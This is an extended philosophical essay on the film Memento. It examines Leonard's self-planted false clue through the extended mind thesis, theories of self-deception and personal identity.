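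He can't fully meet the condition about contrary records. Jimmy's body is still in the basement, the pickup is still outside, and Teddy is alive and eager to talk. Leonard can't burn any of these, or at least he doesn't try. His four-word caption discredits Teddy, the most important witness, in advance. It also makes Leonard less likely to look for the body, since Teddy is the only person who tells him to. The caption does more to deceive him than the burning of the photographs.

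### Whether Teddy was telling the truth

Of Teddy's claims in scene A, the best supported is that Leonard had already killed somebody before Jimmy. Klein points out to a correspondent that in the blood-covered photograph, Leonard already has the tattoo about John G raping and killing his wife, so the photograph was taken after the attack, when he had begun his hunt. Somebody else held the camera. It's hard to explain why Leonard is so happy in it unless he has just killed a man he took for John G. But the photograph doesn't show who the victim was. Teddy says it was the real attacker, but he has just passed Jimmy off to Leonard as John G, so his word is weak evidence.

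The claim that Catherine survived and Leonard killed her with insulin is much more doubtful. Leonard's flashes of an injection are poor evidence either way.

One of Klein's correspondents found a neater clue. In Leonard's story about Sammy Jankis, Sammy's wife tests him by turning back her wristwatch before asking for another injection, which is odd because Sammy never looks at it. When Leonard has the escort lay out his wife's belongings, they include a wind-up clock along with intimate things like a hairbrush and a worn book. The same clock stands by the bed in his flashbacks. The correspondent suggests that Catherine turned back this clock to test Leonard, and that he moved the test into Sammy's story and changed the clock into a watch. Klein called this a "terrific point". The theory is ingenious, but the clock may be there simply because people often keep one by the bed.

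Another correspondent asked how Leonard could know what happened in the Jankises' living room, since he wasn't there and Sammy couldn't have remembered it. Klein had always assumed that Mrs Jankis left a note before her experiment, so that nobody would accuse Sammy of murder. The film doesn't mention a note, but nothing rules it out.

Much of the remaining evidence for Teddy's version comes from outside the film. Gillard, comparing the film with the short story, attributes the film's official website to Jonathan Nolan. The site dates the attack to 24 February 1997 and lists Catherine in critical condition afterwards. A psychiatric report on the site, apparently from early 1998, refers to her as dead. According to other documents, Leonard entered a mental institution about nine months after the attack and later escaped. If all this belongs to the story, Catherine lived for some time after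 the attack, and Teddy's version becomes far more plausible.

Klein says the website is apparently part of the official canon. Kania acknowledges the case for that view but argues against it. Christopher Nolan oversaw the site, and in some interviews he described *Memento* as an extended work made up of the film and the website. The DVDs include the site's material. The limited edition is packaged as Leonard's file from the institution, and viewers must get through a mock psychological test to play the film.

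Against this, Kania notes that Nolan has also said, including in an interview on the DVDs, that viewers can work out what happened by watching the film closely. His main, more general objection is that an artist's word doesn't settle what kind of thing the artist has made, especially in a popular form with settled conventions. He imagines Nolan insisting that *Memento* consisted of a film and a small pile of wood shavings in his garden shed. An avant-garde artist might get away with that, but Nolan was working in mainstream cinema, and audiences took *Memento* to be a film. In his introduction to the book of essays, Kania adds that nothing clearly marks *Memento* as a hybrid work.

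Kania says that without the website, the claim that Leonard had been in an institution would be unjustifiable. The split-second shot of him in Sammy's chair isn't enough, because the film draws parallels between the two men throughout.

Kania's argument about what counts as part of the work is persuasive, though someone who only wants to know what Nolan had in mind could still reasonably look at the site. However, the site's psychiatric report, as Klein describes it, suggests that Leonard thinks his wife is still alive, while in the film he is certain that she died on the night of the attack. Anyone who accepts the site as evidence would have to explain how a man who can't form new memories changed his mind about that.

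After four cinema viewings and a fifth on videotape, Klein no longer believed Nolan's claim that close viewing would reveal the truth.

Whether Teddy is telling the truth matters less than one might expect. Suppose he invented the whole story, Catherine died as Leonard remembers, Sammy was real, and nobody has yet caught the second attacker. Leonard still has no evidence that Teddy is that attacker. He knows that Teddy's name fits, that Teddy set him up to kill Jimmy, and that Teddy wants the money. None of this shows that Teddy was in the Shelbys' bathroom during the attack. Leonard's act is in one way worse in this version, because the real John G would still be free and Leonard would have sent his later self after someone else.

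Leonard decides that Teddy can be his John G and then burns evidence. A defender might say that he sincerely suspects Teddy, who is called John G, deals with drug dealers and knows a great deal about the case, and people have suspected others on less. But Leonard doesn't treat this as a suspicion to check, by questioning Teddy about the night of the attack or writing "Teddy's real name is John G, check him", which would have been true and useful. Even if Teddy happened to be the attacker, Leonard would have made up the case against him. Philosophers disagree about whether that should also count as *self-deception*.

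### Earl's notes in "Memento Mori"

In Jonathan Nolan's short story, as in the film, an attacker has killed the hero's wife and damaged his memory. The hero, Earl, also writes to a later self who won't remember. Friends of Words' *Memento Mori by Jonathan Nolan* (2020) describes him as locked in a hospital room, using notes to work towards a revenge he'll never remember taking. He has about ten minutes at a time before he forgets.

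Earl's notes in the short story work very differently from Leonard's. The story opens with one, quoted in MetaFilter's *Memento Mori, a short story written and read by Jonathan Nolan* (2016), which reminds Earl of his wife's joke that he'd be late for his own funeral and guesses that he is now wondering whether he was late for hers. The note is cruel, but its writer is open about who he is and what the reader must be feeling. In a passage reproduced in Longform's *Memento Mori*, Earl finds a brain scan by the door, labelled "YOUR BRAIN", with the damage circled in marker, so he can see the dark patch himself. Leonard has no comparable evidence for Fact 6, which is tattooed on his thigh.

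In the notes about revenge, the writer argues for it. In a passage quoted by TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the writer tells Earl the question is whether he wants to do something about what happened and whether revenge matters to him. The writer says that most people plot for a few weeks and then let it go, and that Earl would probably have done the same before. But the writer tells him he is now "not the man you used to be. Not even half," and that his endless grief and anger are no use without direction.

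This is not gentle, and it may not be fair. The writer plays on Earl's shame, and he can repeat the same speech every ten minutes to someone who never remembers hearing it. On a bad day, Earl might give in to an argument he would otherwise reject. Like Leonard, Earl forgets and has to rely on his own handwriting, but the writer tells him openly what he wants and why, so Earl could read the notes through and decide to stay in bed.

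He doesn't. He escapes and kills the man, and the story leaves no doubt that he found the right one.

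## Whether the notes count as Leonard's beliefs

Leonard doesn't believe that Teddy's licence-plate number is John G's when he copies it down in scene A, but he does when he reads it off his thigh in scene T, two days later. For most of the time in between, the number is under his trousers and he isn't thinking about it. He may believe it even then if, as *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues, writing outside a person's head can be part of what that person believes. Clark later used Leonard as an example. If the argument is right, Leonard arranged in scene A for a tattooist to give him a false belief, not just a false clue.

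### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whom Clark and Chalmers cite, calculated that a quarter-turn takes about a second mentally and about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of working it out in their heads.

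Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same job outside the skull. They conclude that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it counts as thinking outside it too.

They extend this to beliefs with a story about two museum-goers. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street as well.

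Even before she thought about it, Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street. Philosophers call this a *dispositional* belief, and most of a person's beliefs are dispositional at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to deny that Otto had such a belief too, since his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

The usual reply is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he looks. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He answers that we could equally say that Inga believes her memory holds the address and then consults it. He argues that nobody says this because the extra step explains nothing, and that Otto uses his notebook with as little thought as Inga uses her memory.

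Not everything that a person could look up is a belief, of course. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. Constancy: where the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. Access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads there straight away.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

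Clark and Chalmers consider constancy, access and automatic endorsement crucial. They are less sure about past endorsement, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also ask whether Otto would believe a false entry if somebody had tampered with his notebook, but give no definite answer.

### What Clark says about Leonard

Clark's later paper, *Memento's Revenge*, opens with an exasperated character shouting at Leonard that he doesn't know anything, and that in ten minutes he won't even know they had this conversation. Leonard thinks that he does come to know new things, with the help of his photographs and tattoos, and Clark asks which of them is right. He says that Leonard's notes and tattoos could count as additions to his long-term knowledge and beliefs, as long as they meet a few simple conditions. (Fact 6 couldn't be knowledge, since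 it's false, but people can believe false things.)

In this paper Clark gives only three conditions, leaving out past endorsement. He thinks they give sensible results. A book in his home library doesn't qualify, and neither does Google on a phone, because he wouldn't automatically trust what he found there. Other people usually don't qualify, though they could in rare cases.

Smart applies the same view to the film more directly, and describes Leonard's mind as an extended one that includes the records he has made. Clark spends most of the paper on Otto and returns to Leonard only in the last lines, where he asks whether Leonard really gains a belief every time he gets a tattoo, and jokes that the reader had better wait for the sequel. Leonard's case is harder than Otto's because Otto, unlike Leonard, never writes anything in his notebook that he thinks is untrue, a difference that Clark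 doesn't discuss.

### Fact 6 under the four conditions

Leonard comes close to constancy in matters involving John G. When Natalie gives him the registration, he compares it with his tattoos before deciding anything. But he needs to know the plate number at all times, and it is tattooed on his thigh, where his trousers cover it. Suppose he had walked past Teddy's parked car on the second day. If Inga had memorised a killer's plate number and passed his car, she might well have stopped. Leonard would probably have kept walking, because nothing about a parked car would prompt him to check the tattoo.

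He also couldn't see "Never answer the phone" while he was on the phone, because it was under a bandage. Clark and Chalmers admit that their account might not apply to Otto if he often couldn't get at his notebook when he needed it.

Leonard's access is excellent in other ways. The number tattooed on his thigh is always with him, and once he looks, he can read it in a second. Clark and Chalmers say it doesn't matter that Otto is briefly disconnected from his notebook when he showers. Leonard's tattoos are easiest to read in the shower, when no clothes cover them.

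Fact 6 easily meets Clark's condition of automatic endorsement, which requires only that people trust such a record about as much as a clear memory. In scene T Leonard carefully checks a name and a photograph, but he doesn't question that the plate is John G's. He trusts his records more than memory, as he explains to Teddy over lunch.

The lie matters to the condition of past endorsement. When Leonard writes down the license plate number, he knows it is Teddy's, but he doesn't accept what the label "Fact 6" implies, so the note doesn't result from his having endorsed that information.

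Clark and Chalmers describe Twin Otto, who is just like Otto except that he once wrote by mistake that the museum was on 51st Street. They say that he believes it is on 51st Street, and he walks there. His entry is as false as Fact 6, but presumably he believed it when he wrote it. Under the past-endorsement condition, his entry can therefore count as a belief, but Leonard's note cannot.

The tattoo is a harder case than the note, because Leonard may already have forgotten the lie when he orders the tattoo. If he has, the tattoo strictly meets the past-endorsement condition, though the note it is based on did not. "He is the one" also meets the condition, because he writes it in good faith.

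As Clark and Chalmers word it, the condition excludes a planted record but not a copy made by someone who believed it. They could exclude such copies too by requiring that whoever first recorded the information also believed it, but that seems too strict, because plenty of ordinary beliefs began as somebody else's lie.

### Whether the reader can believe what the writer didn't

Once Leonard has read the tattoo on his thigh, he believes Fact 6 in the ordinary way, inside his head, and nobody in this debate needs to deny it. People who are taken in by a lie often believe something the liar didn't, and after a reset Leonard is like a man hearing his own lie for the first time. The dispute is about whether he already believes Fact 6 before he looks.

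Suppose past endorsement isn't necessary, as in Clark's later list. While Leonard still remembers the derelict building, he wouldn't accept Fact 6 if he read it, because he knows where it came from. A few minutes later, he would accept it. The note hasn't changed, so he has acquired a belief purely by forgetting. This sounds odd, but ordinary memory can work similarly. Someone who hears a rumour from a known liar may come to believe it after forgetting who told them.

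If past endorsement is necessary, the note in Leonard's pocket is only a false message, and he has no belief about John G's car until he reads it. Clark and Chalmers allow either answer. They say in a footnote that a person's history may be part of what makes something a belief, but that anyone who dislikes this can drop the historical conditions and consider only how the information functions now.

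"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook entry as a belief because it explains where he walks. Fact 6 explains where Leonard goes equally well whether he was sincere, mistaken or lying when he wrote it, so dropping the requirement that he once endorsed the note seems to fit the paper's argument better. On that reading, Fact 6 can still be one of his beliefs even though he lied. A more serious obstacle is that his trousers cover the tattooed number on most of the occasions when he might use it.

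Gertler objects to the whole approach. She argues that it adds mental states that explain nothing further, and that it conflicts with strong intuitions about people's special access to their own minds. Leonard's case illustrates the second objection well. If his tattoos are his beliefs, Natalie reads his beliefs when she sees him undressed, and she may read some of them before he does.

Clark replies to a similar worry from the philosopher Martin Davies that other people could read Otto's notebook, but Otto is special because he automatically accepts what it contains. This does distinguish Leonard from Natalie, because he accepts the plate number as a fact about the man who killed his wife, while she treats it as a number she can have traced.

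### How a tattoo differs from a memory

Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, accepts that what makes something a belief or a memory is the job it does, but argues that a notebook doesn't do memory's job. Remembering rebuilds the past each time, and what comes back feels more or less certain, so Inga can be unsure of the museum's address. Otto's notebook records the address and his lunch five years ago with no difference in certainty, and any doubt has to come from Otto as he reads. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, similarly objects that the story of Otto and Inga makes Inga's memory too much like a notebook.

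Clark had already replied to a similar objection from Terry Dartnall. Clark agrees that biological memory is active and a notebook isn't, but he thinks this doesn't matter as long as the information, once retrieved, guides reasoning in the usual way. He also argues that someone can memorise a Latin text by rote without understanding a word of it, and most people would still call that knowledge of a sort.

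This is a fair defence of calling Otto's entry a belief, but Popple's observation matters a great deal in Leonard's case. Leonard had no confidence in Fact 6 when he wrote it but has almost complete confidence when he reads it later, and nothing in the words or the ink shows the difference.

Joseph Levine's "Leonard's system: why doesn't it work?" is one of two chapters in Kania's edited collection that bear on the same comparison. According to Kania's summary, Levine argues that an "architectural" view of the mind explains the system's failure better than the theory that Leonard's mementos are simply part of his mind. On the architectural view, the mind consists of a central processor and modules, each doing one specialised job in isolation from the others.

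The architectural view would presumably treat the tattoos like street signs. Leonard has to look at a tattoo and read it before his central processor can use it, and he can take in only a few at a time. Something he remembered, by contrast, would be available when it became relevant.

That would explain very well the phone warning he found too late. It explains Fact 6 less well, because Leonard finds, reads and understands it easily, and the problem is what he chose to write. Still, an ordinary memory would have given him some protection, because he would have remembered copying the number from Teddy's car as well as the number itself.

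Remembering a number is different from remembering writing it down, but people tend to confuse such kinds of remembering. Sutton (2009), in *The Feel of the World*, examines the many interrelated processes that we call memory. The chapter's subtitle mentions habits and "exograms", which are memory records kept outside the brain. Kania reports that Sutton finds the film remarkably detailed on how some of these processes overlap.

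Leonard still has the habits that make him reach into his pocket, and he has exograms (external records) for facts, but he can't replace the memory of an episode. Otto and Inga don't show why this matters, because neither of them needs to remember how they learned a museum's address. But if Leonard could remember how he came to record Fact 6, he would know it was a lie.

### Sabotage by other people, and by the owner

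Sterelny (2004), in *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, objects that other people have access to notebooks and other external records. The parts of a brain have evolved to cooperate, so signals between them should have become more reliable and need less checking. But perception has to cope with other creatures that hide, bluff and cheat, so people and animals guard against deception when they take in information from outside. Because Otto has to perceive his notebook, Sterelny concludes that it isn't part of Otto's mind.

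Clark agrees about the danger but doubts that people are so careful. He cites experiments in which viewers of a short film clip miss large changes to the scene while attending to something else. He thinks they miss the changes because they rely on the scene to stay the same, much as they would rely on a memory. He says that the less people actually guard against deception by a source of information, the more that source resembles one inside the head.

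So a notebook can stop being part of a mind. If Otto noticed that somebody was altering his entries and began to double-check them, Clark would no longer count them as beliefs. Sterelny might answer that how easily a person can be fooled matters more than whether they feel the need to be careful. Clark replies that a clever enough trickster, such as an alien able to interfere with a person's synapses, could easily corrupt any source. He would go by the normal level of risk, and thinks people's habits are a good guide to it. So if Otto doesn't worry about tricksters forging his handwriting, perhaps he doesn't need to.

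Both philosophers have other people in mind as the deceivers. So does Sterelny in a later discussion described in Spurrett's *The Extended Cuckoo*. Sterelny thinks tampering is a serious danger mainly in high-stakes dealings between individuals, such as somebody altering Otto's notebook. He considers public records like subway maps safer, partly because many people use them. Leonard's tattoo lacks that protection because there is only one copy and one regular user.

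Spurrett thinks Sterelny is still too optimistic, and imagines a reed-warbler that counts its feeding trips by putting a marker in its nest after each one, and stops at three. A cuckoo chick can keep the bird feeding it by throwing out a marker whenever there is more than one, without adding anything false. Leonard does much the same when he burns the two Polaroids, either of which might have led him to stop hunting. Unlike the chick, though, he is tampering with his own count.

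A forger has to get hold of Otto's notebook and imitate his handwriting, but Leonard doesn't have to do either to mislead his later self. He also knows how his later self checks things, so he can plant a number that will hold up when somebody traces it.

Inga can't do this to herself, at least not in the same way. She can't decide at noon that by one o'clock she will remember the museum as being on 51st Street. What goes into her memory depends largely on what she takes to be true, even if she is wrong, while Otto can write anything in his notebook. This may be the difference between the two cases that Clark and Chalmers most needed to consider, and past endorsement is their only condition that addresses it. Clark leaves that condition out of the paper that begins with Leonard.

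The case also weakens Clark's claim that people's habits are a good guide to the risk. Leonard guards against Teddy and Natalie but trusts his own handwriting because he assumes they can't forge it. That makes sense as long as the writer and the reader want the same thing, but in scene A the writer wants Teddy dead, while the reader will want to kill the man who attacked his wife. Sterelny calls an environment "hostile" when others with competing interests produce misleading signals in it, and Leonard has become one of the hostile parties. Spurrett does allow that part of an agent might manipulate the rest, which is closer to Leonard's case, though the parts of him that conflict are two days apart.

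Clark could accept all this and still call Fact 6 one of Leonard's beliefs, because Leonard can treat a record as he would a memory even if he shouldn't. But he would need a different kind of safeguard against deception. Parsell (2006) argues, in reply to Sterelny, that guarding against deception needn't add to a person's mental load, because some of the safeguards can be in the outside world too. Leonard's tattoo "Consider the source" is one, but if he applied it to Fact 6, he would find that he was the source.

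If Leonard discovered that he had misled himself, he would have reason to doubt everything in his own handwriting. By Clark's standard, none of it would then count as his beliefs until he forgot the discovery at the next memory reset and trusted his notes again. To stay suspicious, he would have to leave himself a note warning against his own notes, and he would believe it because he recognised his handwriting.

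## Whether misleading one's later self is self-deception, and who is responsible

The hero of a film noir is often ruined by his own pride or greed, and a critic may say he has betrayed himself. Kania points out that Leonard's self-betrayal is more literal, since he writes the false clue and later believes it, though whether it is fully literal depends on whether the betrayer and the betrayed are the same person. Philosophers also disagree about whether a trick like his is self-deception. Both answers affect how much to blame him, because people tend to hold a self-deceiver partly at fault for what he believes, since he could have faced the facts, but usually excuse the victim of someone else's lie.

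### Two puzzles about lying to oneself

When Teddy tells Leonard that Jimmy is John G, Teddy knows it is false and Leonard believes it. If one person were both deceiver and deceived, he would apparently have to believe both that Jimmy was John G and that Jimmy wasn't. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls this the *static* puzzle because it concerns a self-deceiver's state of mind.

Mele's *dynamic* puzzle is how anyone could get into that state. A lie usually fails if the victim knows about it, and someone who sets out to deceive himself knows about the lie, so his plan ought to fail.

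Both puzzles assume that the person deceives and falls for the deception at the same time. Leonard sets up the deception in scene A and falls for it in scene T, many resets later, so he never has to hold both beliefs about the licence plate at once. He knows the plan when he makes it but has forgotten it by the time it has to fool him. In between, the plan continues without anyone having it in mind because the tattoo stays on his thigh.

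### A forged diary and a wrong date

Mele describes a very similar case in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001). Ike, a forgetful prankster, has fooled his friends by imitating their handwriting and making false entries in their diaries. To fool himself, he writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day, knowing that this is untrue and counting on forgetting that he lied. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it.

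Brian McLaughlin gives a more practical example in "Exploring the Possibility of Self-Deception in Belief" (1988). Mary wants to miss an unpleasant meeting some months away. She has a poor memory and a busy life, so she writes a later date for it in her appointment book. When the time comes, she trusts the book and misses the meeting.

Like Mary, Leonard wants his later self to do something, and the false belief is a means to it. But he also wants the belief for its own sake, as Ike might, because having a John G to hunt will make him happier than knowing the hunt is over. He is much surer of forgetting than Ike or Mary, and he burns the photographs, while they leave the rest of the evidence alone. If Mary asked a colleague about the meeting, she would discover her mistake. Leonard's later self does make enquiries, through Natalie, but they make him more confident in the false belief.

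Mele accepts that Ike intentionally deceives himself, though he thinks the case is far from ordinary self-deception. McLaughlin calls Mary's trick a self-induced deception and denies that it is self-deception. They agree almost entirely about what happens in such cases, but disagree about whether a person counts as self-deceived whenever he is both the deceiver and the victim, or only if he is also in a peculiar state of mind where he half knows something and avoids it.

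Leonard clearly passes the first test if the man in scene A and the man in scene T are the same person. He fails the second because by scene T he doesn't know there is a truth about Fact 6 to avoid, so he isn't avoiding it.

### What rival theories say about Fact 6

*Intentionalists* model self-deception on lying to someone else, so they think the self-deceiver intends to produce the false belief. They usually have difficulty finding evidence of such an intention in people who would sincerely deny having one. Leonard is an unusually clear case on this view because he puts his intention into words before he acts.

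Roy Sorensen's "Self-Deception and Scattered Events" (1985) supports the same verdict. He argues that self-deception can be an event with parts spread over time, so the self-deceiver never has to hold contradictory beliefs at one moment. A lie sent by letter on Monday and believed on Thursday is still deception, even if the writer was asleep on Wednesday. Leonard's lie likewise begins in scene A and reaches him in scene T.

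Donald Davidson's stricter account in "Deception and Division" (1985) requires the state of mind that motivates the deception to coexist with the belief it produces. In the strongest cases, that state of mind also sustains the belief. His example is Carlos, who has good reason to expect to fail his driving test but finds the thought painful, so he keeps the bad signs out of mind and comes to believe that he'll pass. Carlos has to keep pushing the signs away because, at some level, he still recognises what they mean. To explain how this is possible, Davidson supposes that boundaries within Carlos's mind keep the conflicting beliefs apart.

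By this standard Leonard isn't self-deceived in scene T. The belief that set off the trick was that Teddy is not the man his tattoos describe, and Leonard has lost it completely. His new belief rests on a tattoo, a driving licence and some sound reasoning. An intentionalist might answer that his motive survives, since he still wants revenge and needs something to live for, but Davidson's account requires more than a surviving wish. Davidson was trying to explain a kind of irrationality, and Leonard's thinking about Fact 6 shows little of it once he has forgotten where it came from.

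Mele himself thinks that ordinary self-deception needs no intention to deceive. A father who badly wants his son to be innocent of theft may dwell on the boy's good points, find excuses for the missing money and never ask the obvious question. His wish affects how he handles the evidence, and he ends up with a false belief that he never planned to have. Mele offers four conditions that are together sufficient for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

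1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant evidence in a biased way because of what he wants.
3. This treatment leads to the belief by a normal route, and not through some freak accident.
4. The evidence he has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

Leonard meets the first of Mele's conditions, and arguably the second and third if burning photographs counts as biased treatment of evidence. He doesn't meet the fourth. In scene A his evidence gives him no good reason to think that Teddy was the attacker, but he doesn't believe it then. By scene T he believes it, and his evidence supports it. The father misreads evidence he still has, whereas Leonard destroys evidence and reads what's left quite well. Leonard therefore isn't deceived in the way the father is, but he may still be deceiving himself, because Mele offers his conditions as sufficient rather than necessary and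 has already accepted Ike's case.

The story of Sammy Jankis may be a better example of ordinary self-deception. In *Remember Leonard Shelby*, Hopkins calls the false entry and the burning of the photographs "crimes" against Leonard's own system. He says they amount to deliberately remembering something false and deliberately forgetting something true. Nobody can do either directly with ordinary memory, but Hopkins thinks people can slowly get the same result by telling themselves a story so often, and with so much feeling, that they come to take it for a memory.

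Hopkins suspects that Leonard has done this with Sammy, because the story is so neat that it seems invented. Sammy's failure to form new habits in the electric-shock test lets Leonard argue that Sammy's condition isn't physical, which leads Mrs Jankis to test him again. Sammy then kills her through an old habit, giving injections. Leonard tells the story flatly, yet it is full of the feeling that is missing from his account of his own life. Hopkins also takes the neatness as support for Teddy, who is otherwise a poor witness.

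This is suggestive, but the symmetry may be the screenwriter's choice rather than a sign that Leonard invented Sammy. If Hopkins is right, though, Leonard deceives himself in two different ways. He doesn't need amnesia to believe his own story about Sammy, since anybody could do that with enough repetition and a strong enough reason not to look too closely. But he couldn't have made himself believe Fact 6 that way, at least not in two days.

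### Why the decision must disappear

Bernard Williams explains in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) why nobody can simply choose a belief. To believe something is to take it to be true. If a man could give himself any belief he liked, true or not, he would know that he could. He would have no reason to regard a belief he got that way as true. He couldn't think both "I believe that Teddy is John G" and "I believe it only because I decided to."

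Williams allows that a person might make himself believe what he wants to by a roundabout route, such as hypnosis. He imagines a father who wants to believe that his son is alive, though the boy has almost certainly drowned. To protect this one false belief from the many true ones that contradict it, the father would have to forget the search, the funeral and his neighbours' sympathy. Williams thinks such a project tends towards destroying the father's whole grasp of reality.

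Leonard begins to face the same difficulty, because he can't burn everything that counts against Fact 6. He still manages to mislead his later self because he doesn't have to erase any memories and he trusts few sources of information.

Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted faith to act as if they had it, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed. Jon Elster replies in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) that the decision to believe can succeed only if the believer also forgets having made it. A sensible plan for acquiring the belief therefore has to include a way to forget the plan. This combines the two puzzles, because the person needs to forget his intention as well as his old opinion.

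Elster's requirement may be slightly too strong. A convert might remember setting out to believe in God for selfish reasons and conclude that God had used even those reasons to lead him to the truth. He can keep his faith because he thinks he now has better grounds for it. Leonard might similarly remember scene A and keep his belief if he later found independent evidence that Teddy was in the bathroom that night. But he never finds any, since the registration shows only who owns the car.

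Leonard therefore does need to forget the decision, and forgetting is easy for him. Pascal's convert has to wait for years of habit to do their work, and can't be sure that they will. Leonard only has to leave the decision out of his notes. (How far wanting to forget helps people with normal memories to do it is a matter for experiment.)

### Ulysses at the mast

Elster named his book after Ulysses, who also made plans against his later self. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He fills his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to pull the ropes tighter if he begs them to let him go. When he hears the song, he begs to be released, but the crew keeps him tied to the mast.

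For Elster, a person binds himself when he sets up some process in the outside world to make himself more likely to act in a particular way later. Ulysses uses ropes and a crew. Leonard's tattoo and photographs arguably meet the definition too, since they are outside his mind and make him much more likely to kill Teddy. But it would be strange to treat the two men as doing the same thing.

Ulysses, bound to the mast, knows that he gave the order to tie him there, and why. He disagrees with it while the Sirens sing, but he still has all the information he had when he gave it. The ropes limit what he can do without changing what he believes. Once the danger has passed, he can look back and judge whether he was right.

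Leonard leaves his later self free to drive away, but gives him false information that leads him to kill Teddy. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he expects his later self to *want* the wrong thing. Leonard's later self wants what he has wanted since the injury, to kill the man who attacked his wife, and the Leonard who writes the note uses that wish to get somebody else killed. He also makes sure that he will never be able to look back and judge what he did.

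The honest note that Kania suggests, to kill Teddy for what he had really done, would have been horrible, but its reader could have considered the reason and refused. Ulysses's later self can't refuse any more than Leonard's can, but Ulysses had agreed to the arrangement with full knowledge of it and would presumably agree again once the song had stopped. It's hard to imagine the Leonard of scene T agreeing to his arrangement if somebody explained it, since he would learn that he was about to avenge his wife on the wrong man. He might well do the same thing again, but he would have to deceive the next reader too.

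### Whether the writer and the reader are one person

Everything so far assumes that Leonard has one later self to deceive and that this later self is him. In PLATO's lesson plan *Personal Identity in Memento*, pupils bring in their baby pictures. They agree that they aren't *qualitatively* identical to the child in the picture, because their looks and minds have changed, but most insist that they are *numerically* identical to it, meaning that there is one individual at two stages of life. Leonard is the opposite case, because he looks and thinks the same from one hour to the next but may not be one individual.

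The doubt goes back to John Locke, who distinguished being the same *man*, which means having the same living body, from being the same *person*, which means having the same consciousness. The course notes on the website rbphilo explain that if a prince's soul moved into a cobbler's body, Locke would hold the person in the cobbler's body responsible for what the prince had done. *Memento and Personal Identity* (Kubie, 2013), a neuroscientist's blog post on the film, quotes a passage that fits Leonard more closely, in which Locke says that if one man could have "distinct incommunicable consciousness at different times", he would be different persons at those times.

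Taken literally, this makes the writer and the reader two persons with one body. The reader in scene T is not conscious of anything the writer did in scene A, and the writer can tell him about it only by leaving a record.

Thomas Reid objected to Locke's view in the eighteenth century. An old general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer, and the young officer remembered a flogging from his boyhood, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general isn't the boy. Later philosophers answered Reid by requiring only a chain of overlapping connections. The rbphilo notes apply this to Leonard. While he is awake, each few minutes of consciousness overlap with the next, so a chain could run through his day even though by the end he can't remember the start.

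The film seems to be evidence against an unbroken chain. In Dodd's bathroom, Leonard forgets his plan all at once rather than gradually. If only the memory he has lost connects the moments before and after the reset, the chain breaks there.

Memory of recent events is only one connection. Derek Parfit, quoted on this point in Matheson's *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2023), also counts beliefs, desires, intentions and character traits. He counts someone today as strongly connected to someone yesterday if they share at least half as many direct connections as real people normally keep from one day to the next. A chain of strong connections makes them psychologically continuous, and most followers of Parfit then consider them one person, provided nobody else has an equal claim.

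Leonard should pass easily. Between Monday and Tuesday, an ordinary person keeps thousands of old memories, nearly all his opinions, his language, his attachments and his temperament, and adds comparatively few memories of Monday. Leonard loses only the new memories.

Kania sees a further problem in how these connections are arranged. After each reset, Leonard carries on from the insurance investigator he was on the night of the attack, not from the man he was ten minutes earlier. His life is therefore more like a series of branches from one trunk than a line. Each branch is continuous with the trunk but, Kania suggests, not with any other branch. Parfit's theory has trouble with branching because a person can't be identical to two different people.

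Kania then weakens this himself. Leonard's old memories have to survive each reset to be there after the next, so they pass from each stage to the following one. His tiredness, moods and new habits carry over too. There is also only one Leonard at any time, whereas the cases that usually worry philosophers involve two people with equally good claims to be the original.

In *Memento and personal identity*, Richard Hanley (2009) explores a middle position. He begins with philosophers' habit of denying what seems like common sense. The common-sense view is that there is one Leonard. According to Kania's summary, Hanley asks whether the name instead refers to a series of "partial persons" who live in the same body. He finds theories that emphasise memory and other psychological links across time most promising, but leaves the question open.

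The phrase "later self" does fit the killing of Teddy in one respect, because several stages of Leonard each do a part between the choice of a target and the shot, and none of them knows about the whole crime. But ordinary people also carry out plans whose beginnings they have forgotten. Kania compares Leonard with someone working for a degree who can no longer reconstruct why he wanted it. Such a person could ask why he should be bound by somebody he no longer is, but he rarely does, which suggests that a missing memory isn't enough to make him feel like a different person.

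The case for one Leonard therefore looks stronger, mainly because his character and aims are so stable. If the writer and the reader are instead two people, then scene A shows one man deceiving another, not self-deception. Teddy had just deceived Leonard in much the same way, passing Jimmy off as John G so that Leonard would kill him. Within minutes, Leonard uses a similar deception to make the next man in his body kill Teddy.

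### Who is to blame for Teddy's death

In "Moral Monster or Responsible Person?", the first chapter of the book of essays on *Memento*, Michael McKenna asks whether Leonard is a moral agent who can be responsible for what he does in the film. In the subtitle, he describes Leonard as a study in defective agency. According to Kania's summary, McKenna finds that he can't answer the question without discussing self-knowledge, personal identity and the role of truth and narrative in a meaningful life.

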